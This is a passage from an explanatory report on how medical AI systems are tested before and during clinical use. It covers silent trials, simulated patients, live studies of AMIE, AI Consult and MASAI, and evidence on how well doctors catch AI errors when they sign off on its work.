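Kwong and colleagues had built a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some infants need surgery. To identify those infants, doctors repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and sometimes add tests with catheters and radioactive tracers. The model used ultrasound images to estimate whether a kidney was obstructed, which the researchers defined as eventually needing surgery.

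The original data covered 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients, and the model did well on a random fifth of them. From August to December 2020, the team ran a silent trial in which clinicians treated patients as usual while separate researchers ran the model on the images from each visit. Except in the third row, the table shows results for the version that used only images. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model detected, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it identified as unobstructed.

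| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with the image format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model labeled every kidney as obstructed. The team had several theories about why, including that the new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right (42%, up from 36%). But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

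The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. JPEG discards some fine detail that PNG keeps, so the same kidney image has slightly different pixel values in each format, though a doctor would hardly see the difference. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.84. The test on the original data couldn't have revealed this fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

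The team had used the first trial's cases to find the fix and then added them to the training data, so those cases could no longer provide a fair test. The second silent trial used 711 new scans from 202 patients.

The repaired model still had weaknesses. It flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys, so about four in five of its flags were false alarms. Its sensitivity was above 90% for both sexes, but the second trial contained only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. A model that missed a fifth of them on average would still flag all six about a quarter of the time. The definition of obstruction is also imperfect because it relies on the decision to operate, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes.

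Kwong and colleagues also assessed more than accuracy. They found that a new user could get a prediction in under a minute. Of the 44 patients and families they surveyed, 68% supported using AI in their care, while some of the others feared it would replace contact with a doctor.

Many silent trials have a narrower focus. Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist who worked on the SickKids trial, later took part in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026). The review considered 891 articles and included 75, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI. Measures of accuracy such as the AUC were common, but researchers often left out how people would work with the system and whether anyone had consulted the clinicians and patients it would affect.

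The University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, which is writing guidance for silent trials, and that she would like the trials to become mandatory. A requirement would do the most good if it covered these neglected questions as well as accuracy, since a hospital could easily meet a bare requirement to run a silent trial by calculating one number.

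### What a silent trial can't show

A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to a system, because they never see it. A study at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, shows how much this matters. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks clinicians' notes and raises a red alert when it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda showed the alerts to about half of its clinicians and ran the tool silently for the rest.

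At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, which a silent trial would also have shown, but clinicians who could see the alerts were doing little more about them than clinicians who couldn't.

A silent trial can also withhold a warning that might have helped a patient. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after a visit in the silent group. The tool had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, and Korom and colleagues think they might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. But an infant with low oxygen also died in the group whose clinicians were meant to see the alerts, although the tool had recommended giving oxygen. It's unclear whether the clinician saw that warning. Before a silent trial, a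 hospital can decide whether someone outside the treating team should watch for the most serious warnings, and when that person may tell the team about them.

Researchers also never see what would have happened under the AI system's choice when it differs from the doctor's, which is when the choice between them matters. Suppose the renewal system and the doctors agree on 950 of 1,000 requests. In the other 50, the patients get what the doctor chose. If the system would have renewed a patient's warfarin and the doctor refused, nobody learns whether she would have had a bleed. Independent clinicians can judge which choice was right, but researchers then have an opinion instead of an observed outcome. The SickKids model mostly avoided this problem because it predicted an event and didn't choose a treatment.

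Agentic systems are harder to test silently because their actions determine what information they receive next. If a warfarin patient's blood test is missing, the agent might ask her about bruising and order a new test, but in a silent trial it can do neither. Her doctor might phone her and change the dose, and the next record the agent reads would reflect the doctor's decisions. Researchers can test each of the agent's steps separately, starting from the record as the doctor left it, but they can't see whether a small early mistake by the agent would have led to a larger one.

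### Simulated patients and test records

Simulation partly fills this gap. A simulated patient is an actor or an AI model playing someone with a particular illness. A test copy of the health record works like the real one, but its patients are invented or anonymous and its orders are never sent out. An agent can use the copy to order a blood test, receive a result and decide what to do about it.

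The team can also stage rare dangers. It might file a blood test under the wrong patient, or have a cardiologist stop the warfarin five minutes before the renewal request, and then run the same case a hundred times. After an update, it can rerun every case. Agents' scores in simulated records, described earlier, suggest that many would fail at this stage.

But a simulated patient who gets the wrong dose has a bleed only if the person who wrote the simulation decided she would, so simulation can't show what a treatment does to people. It also leaves out much of what real patients do.

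Google's experience with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language-model system that interviews patients by text, illustrates the difference. In earlier tests with trained actors, AMIE matched or outperformed primary care doctors at diagnosis, though the doctors also had to work by text, which they don't usually do. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then refined AMIE, partly on conversations with AI-simulated patients, and tested it with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

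Real patients rated AMIE lower than the actors had. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. Older patients often needed more time, because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. Two patients wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for their appointment. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern, both of which the study had excluded. Actors are unlikely to reproduce this mismatch, because their scripts usually give the problem the researchers intend to test.

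### The first live studies

After these tests, a few clinicians usually try the system on a small number of real patients under close supervision. In 2022, Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for this stage. Researchers who follow it should report, among other things, which version of the system they used, how they trained its users, how often users departed from its advice, what errors occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study. These details matter because an early study tests the system and its users together.

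DECIDE-AI is a reporting standard and doesn't set criteria that a system must meet, so a study can follow it and still describe a system that nobody should use. It covers systems that support clinicians' decisions, so a team testing an autonomous agent would need to report more, such as every action the agent took and who could have stopped it.

Researchers don't always use it. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for studies of language models, and Korom and colleagues followed SQUIRE 2.0, which covers quality improvement. Brodeur and colleagues do disclose that they replaced the system's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because the system had become slow. They expected little loss of performance, but their results come from both models.

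### AMIE in a Boston clinic

The AMIE study took place between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, one hundred adults answered AMIE's questions about their symptoms in a chat. AMIE then gave them possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

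A physician watched every conversation live over a video call, with camera and microphone off. These supervisors had instructions to interrupt if any of four things happened:

- The patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

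After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment, as planned, to review all the data before continuing. They did not change the protocol.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Supervisors added something three times, to ask a question that would rule out an emergency, to advise when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. But even if about 3% of conversations would need to be stopped in the long run, a sample of only 100 could include none. The patients were also a selected group, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. None of the participants needed emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would recognize a real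 patient who did.

Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who had attended their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%) and at the top in 55 (56%). AMIE's confidence did not predict whether it was right, which suggests that confidence may be a poor basis for deciding which cases to escalate.

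The study also included a small silent trial. AMIE wrote a plan of tests and treatment for each patient, which the researchers didn't show to patients or their doctors. Physicians who didn't know who had written each plan then rated AMIE's plans against the doctors' own. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the health record, and had often read AMIE's transcript as well.

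The study shows that AMIE can interview a selected group of patients while a doctor watches, and that most doctors who read the results found them helpful. It had no control group, so it can't show whether patients got better care. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs many of the researchers.

There is much less evidence on autonomous action. AMIE sent messages to patients without prior approval, so it acted autonomously in this narrow sense, although a doctor could interrupt at once. It did not order tests, prescribe drugs or decide who needed an appointment. Having a doctor watch each conversation uses more of doctors' time than it saves. In other tests, with simulated patients, doctors reviewed AMIE's proposals after the conversation, which the next section examines.

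### AI Consult in Kenya

Much of Kenya's primary care comes from clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. At Penda, AI Consult checks their work whenever they finish a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It shows a green check mark, a yellow warning they can ignore, or a red alert they must acknowledge before continuing. The clinical officer makes every decision. During the studies described here, the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

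Penda introduced the tool in steps. The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice, though one case had too little documentation to assess. The second version ran automatically, and Penda gave it to about half the clinicians, chosen at random, from January 30 to April 18, 2025.

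The first month revealed problems that earlier testing had missed. The tool was too slow when many clinicians used it at once, so its advice could arrive after they had moved on. Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and told them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

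Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, though their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49% with the tool.

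When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only moderately more often than chance would produce. They also relied on written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it.

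Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a later randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. No author lists an OpenAI affiliation, though three work at Penda.

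Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the balance between the two groups varied by clinic. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw comparison is misleading. But the adjusted estimate is also compatible with a range from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

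The tool did improve clinicians' records again, with experts more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had AI Consult. But the trial found no improvement in several measures of actual care, including correct antibiotic use and treatment for high blood pressure. Better records may do little for patients who mostly have infections and recover anyway. A modest benefit would also be hard to detect with failures at only 2%.

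Individual patients may still benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. The officer says she would have missed it without AI Consult. The tool helped in this case because a trained person was there to examine the child with a stethoscope.

These studies tested a system that gives advice, and the trial's figures are a reason not to assume that it could safely act by itself. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and rated the advice unsafe or inappropriate, at least to some degree, in 42. A clinician can reject such advice, but an agent would carry it out. Skipping human review whenever the tool shows green would also be unsafe, because physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in about a third of the visits that ended with a green rating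 for treatment.

The clinicians weren't a reliable safeguard either. They fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232, and the experts considered their choice unjustified in 716 cases. The tool depended on clinicians to examine the patient and write the notes it read, so these results don't show that it should decide instead.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

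The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI-supported breast cancer screening on a much larger scale. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and assigned it to one radiologist or two based on the score, according to Lund University. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. An interim analysis of about 80,000 women, published in 2023, found that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

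Finding more cancers at screening isn't enough to show that a method is better, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. So the trial's main outcome was interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The measure captures cancers that the radiologists and software missed, but researchers have to wait about two years for the results.

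The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The result was "non-inferior", meaning that the researchers could rule out an increase in interval cancers larger than a limit they had set beforehand. According to epocrates, sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

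The journal's press release, carried by ecancer, went further than the main result, saying that AI-supported screening reduced later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%. That is the difference between 1.76 and 1.55, or about 93 women in one group and 82 in the other. With numbers this small, the data are compatible with anything from roughly a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial gives good evidence that the AI method is about as safe as two readers, but only weak evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

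Of these studies, MASAI provides the strongest evidence for supervised use. It was large and randomized, measured an outcome that matters to patients, and listed funding from public bodies and a cancer charity. It also tested one autonomous decision. For many women, the software's score determined that only one radiologist would read the mammogram, and nobody approved that decision case by case.

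At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial can't show how many cancers the software would miss if it cleared low-risk mammograms on its own. A radiologist may have caught some cancers in mammograms that the software scored as low-risk. Researchers could estimate how many the software would miss from the stored scores, but they would need another trial to find out how women fare when no radiologist reads their mammograms.

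## What human sign-off catches and what it misses

The protection that sign-off gives patients depends on the share of the AI system's mistakes that the clinician catches:

errors reaching patients = AI error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a prescription renewal system gets 4% of requests wrong. If doctors catch 90% of the errors, 4% × 0.1 = 0.4% of requests still go wrong. If they catch only 40%, 4% × 0.6 = 2.4% go wrong, six times as many, even though a doctor has signed every prescription in both cases.

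A hospital can't tell from its own logs what share of errors its doctors catch, because the logs record only the errors doctors corrected. If doctors reject 16 of 1,000 proposed renewals, all of them rightly, there may have been 16 errors in total, and the doctors caught them all, or there may have been 40, and they caught 40%.

The share caught is also an average over different kinds of error. A doctor can see a tenfold overdose on the screen, but if the system built its summary from last night's record, she can't see that a cardiologist stopped the drug this morning. Suppose the system makes visible errors in 3% of requests, of which doctors catch 90%, and hidden errors in 1%, of which they catch 10%. Doctors then miss errors in 0.3% + 0.9% = 1.2% of requests, and most of those errors are hidden. A hospital with these rates would prevent more errors by showing doctors the live record than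 by asking them to concentrate harder.

### Why doctors may miss more when errors are rare

A doctor who finds a mistake in one of every 25 renewals has a reason to keep looking. If only one in 1,000 has a mistake, she may go weeks without finding one and start approving requests by habit. Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

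A better AI system can therefore make sign-off less effective and, in a bad case, leave patients worse off. If the system's error rate falls from 4% to 1% but the share of errors caught at sign-off falls from 90% to 40%, the rate of errors reaching patients rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. In this example, patients are worse off only if the share caught falls below 60%, so most improvements to the software should still help.

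Experiments usually contain far more errors than a doctor would meet in practice, because researchers would otherwise need thousands of cases. In the three main experiments below, between a fifth and a half of the cases contained bad advice. Doctors in a clinic, where errors are rarer, might catch a smaller share of them than the volunteers did. But volunteers may be less careful than doctors because they know no patient will suffer if they miss something.

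### Mammogram readers and wrong ratings

In an early experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The first two columns of figures below show the results as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The last column applies the sign-off formula to a system with a 4% error rate.

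| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 3.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.2% |

Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the study didn't use a real AI product. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same images unaided.

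Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so chance may partly explain why the very experienced readers' figure didn't change.

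### Doctors checking drafted messages

Many American clinics use AI to draft replies to messages patients send through an online portal. In this simple form of sign-off, a doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors answered 18 simulated messages, and the researchers had put errors in four of the drafts.

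Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. That is a catch rate of about 25% to 35%, so a system with a 4% error rate would still send faulty messages 2.6% to 3.0% of the time. Medical Economics reports that the doctors nevertheless welcomed the tool as a time-saver. Only four errors were planted, so the result depends heavily on how hard those errors were to spot.

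*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a New York City health system and found that they used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. This low use isn't evidence that they catch errors, because people also ignore drafts that are merely long or badly worded. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply, which gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that errors in drafts can use up the time the drafts are meant to save.

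### Trials with faulty language-model advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomized trial to test whether doctors would do better if they understood how language models fail. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

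*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The group with flawed advice also named the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and half of the cases had no planted error, so the effect on someone who read a wrong answer was presumably larger than the average.

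The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to make doctors reliable checkers, but it couldn't test whether flawed advice is worse than none, because every physician was offered advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were on their own. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. By that reasoning, a doctor should catch more errors in a renewal, which she can compare with the patient's record, than in a diagnosis she would have to redo from scratch.

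Some evidence from real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A program trained to identify which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help did little better than chance, and doctors with and without that help didn't differ detectably in their diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. These doctors kept making their own decisions, but the results would have been the same if they had paid little attention to the chatbot. The trial also planted no errors to see whether doctors would catch them.

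### AMIE with a physician's approval

AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients, needed a doctor watching every chat in the Boston study. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, in which the doctor comes in afterwards:

1. The AI interviews the patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that break this rule.
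2. The AI writes a medical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A primary care doctor reads the note, and the conversation if she wants to, at a time that suits her.
4. She edits the text and approves the message, or asks for a follow-up consultation instead.

The patients were actors playing 60 written scenarios. For comparison, the actors also consulted early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who worked under the same restrictions. The supervising doctors didn't know which notes came from the AI.

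Supervising g-AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation, though this figure compares two separate studies, both of text consultations rather than ordinary visits. If a text consultation took ten minutes, a review would take about six, which is still far longer than the few seconds a doctor might spend approving each renewal. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were longer.

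g-AMIE's own work was good. Its first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of the scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the early-career doctors, as graded by another AI model. The supervising doctors approved its message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

But independent physicians judged that the doctors' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. Supervisors' edits to the human groups' notes improved the diagnoses in 17% to 20% of scenarios.

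Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons. The human groups' diagnoses started from a lower level, so they had more room to improve. The supervisors had no training in this kind of review, and the physicians who judged the edits may have wanted different things from a note. The edits did improve g-AMIE's follow-up plans, and supervisors corrected some of its factual errors. In one scenario, g-AMIE missed pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

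The most important number for sign-off is the share of dangerous errors that supervisors catch. Nobody can calculate it from this study because the researchers didn't plant such errors in g-AMIE's notes. Supervisors also complained that they couldn't easily contact the patient, as a doctor in doubt often would in practice. They found the reviews tiring even though they did only a few and had no other patients waiting.

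### Can a reviewer lower accuracy?

The sign-off formula assumes that a reviewer only removes errors. A reviewer can also change a correct decision into a wrong one, which adds a second term:

errors reaching patients = AI error rate × (1 − share caught) + share the AI gets right × share of those the reviewer spoils

If an AI system is wrong in 4% of cases and the reviewer catches 40% of those errors, she prevents errors in 1.6% of cases. If she also changes 1.7% of the correct decisions to wrong ones, she introduces about as many errors as she prevents. If the system improves to a 1% error rate and she still catches 40% of the errors, that break-even rate falls to about 0.4%, so she has to make fewer mistakes of her own for the review to reduce errors overall.

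Some researchers think doctors are already on the wrong side of this line for certain tasks. Besides the g-AMIE edits, they can cite *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it. Physicians who had access to the model therefore gained almost none of that advantage.

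This result is weaker evidence against sign-off than it first appears. The physicians used the model as one reference among others, rather than approving or rejecting its decisions. The cases were also written summaries, so someone had already done a large part of a doctor's work by examining the patient and selecting the relevant facts. Results also vary between studies. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors have training or a workflow designed for collaboration.

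Counting errors on both sides equally also ignores how much harm each one does. A patient whose statin renewal is wrongly rejected probably waits a few days, but one whose warfarin renewal is wrongly approved may bleed. A reviewer who wrongly changes three good decisions for each bad one she stops could still be worth having if her own mistakes are mostly overcautious.

The evidence so far gives reason to doubt that having doctors edit an AI system's diagnoses will improve them. There is a stronger case for letting doctors block dangerous actions. Some of AI Consult's red alerts in Kenya gave bad advice, and nobody would stop an agent acting alone from following advice like that.

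### Loss of skill

A doctor can catch an AI system's mistakes only while she still knows how to do the task. If she stops doing the task herself because the system does it, she may catch a smaller share of its mistakes over the years, even if the software doesn't change.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, as The Hospitalist describes. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centers introduced the tool. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6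 to 10.5), HMP Global Learning Network reports. At that rate, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 colonoscopies.

According to Scimex, the researchers stress that the study was observational. Random assignment began only after the tool arrived, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from anything else that changed between the two periods, such as which patients came or how busy the doctors were. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for factors the researchers didn't record. Detection rates also fell more in centers where they had started higher. The researchers took this as a sign that even skilled doctors can lose ability, but chance alone tends to produce the same pattern, because an unusually high result is often followed by a more ordinary one.

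A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
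|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before, although six of the 13 doctors had a lower rate and five had a higher one.

The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues studied unassisted work by doctors who were still using AI on other patients, while Pedersen and colleagues studied doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. A doctor who relies on the AI's marks might search less carefully on days without them, then recover after they are permanently removed.

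The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. For experienced doctors, its results are compatible with a range from 24% lower odds of finding a growth to 12% higher. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so their improvement could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A doctor who signs off on an AI system's work for years would also be in a situation closer to that of the Polish doctors, since nobody takes the system away.

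### The reviewer who takes the blame

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone raises a different objection, about the reviewer's purpose. A reviewer who takes the blame for a failure protects the company and the technology, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish argues that automation had reduced the pilots' practice, and that they then had to take over at the most difficult moment.

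Sign-off can put a doctor in a similar position. The hospital sets how many renewals she must approve, and the developer decides what appears on her screen. If a patient is harmed, the record shows that she approved the renewal and missed the error, but not that she had to approve 300 other requests that afternoon. The law may well hold her responsible, as described earlier, whether or not she had a fair chance of catching the error.

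A hospital or developer might be content with review that catches few errors, because the reviewer can still absorb the blame. But a reviewer can also catch errors, and measuring the share caught would show how well the review works. A low share would also be the best defense for a doctor blamed for missing an error.

### Ways to improve review

**Deciding first.** A doctor could record her own decision before the software shows her the AI system's. She then can't just adopt its answer, and if the two disagree, she knows to look again. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that interventions of this kind, such as asking people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, reduced over-reliance more than explaining the suggestion did. However, the task was about the ingredients of meals, and people liked the most effective designs least. Deciding first also removes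 most of the time saving, because the doctor does the whole task herself.

**Explanations and warnings.** The review of medical education reports that explanations of the AI's reasoning don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A warning about the particular case did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors in the advice on three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing the average rating that three language models from different families had given the advice.

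Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit may be small. Because the physicians got both cues together, the trial doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, or work from the same outdated record, the light will be green and give the doctor another reason to approve the error.

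A hospital can test a doctor's review by planting invented requests with known errors in her queue and counting how many she rejects. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Planting test cases is the most direct way to measure the share of errors she catches, and it also makes errors less rare, which may keep her alert. The software must stop every test prescription from leaving the clinic, even if she approves it.

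The method needs a fair number of cases for a precise estimate. If doctors catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real errors, or the hospital won't learn how well doctors catch those. The mammogram, message and language-model experiments all used planted errors, so the measurement is well tried, but they weren't designed to show whether regular tests make doctors more careful in everyday work.

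**Limits on workload.** Checking 1,000 renewals at 30 seconds each takes one doctor more than eight hours. At three minutes each, it takes 50 hours, or about a day's work for six doctors. A hospital that wants real checks has to decide how long each one should take and employ enough people to do them. None of the experiments described here varied how many cases a doctor had to check, so they don't show where the limit should be. A hospital could find its own limit by planting test cases at different times of day and seeing when doctors start to catch a smaller share of them.

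**Reviewing only doubtful cases.** The hospital could instead send doctors only the doubtful cases. In the earlier example of good escalation, the system made 40 errors in 1,000 requests and escalated 300 requests, which contained 30 of the errors. Errors then make up 10% of what the doctor sees instead of 4%, and she has more than three times as long for each request. If she catches 90% of those 30 errors, she misses 3. Another 10 are in the requests nobody checked, so 13 errors get through in total.

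A doctor who reviewed all 1,000 requests would have to catch more than 67.5% of the errors to do better. Most catch rates in the experiments were well below that. But the comparison depends on escalation working this well. If the system chose the 300 at random, 28 errors would go unchecked, and a doctor who reviewed everything would need to catch only about 27% of all the errors to match it.

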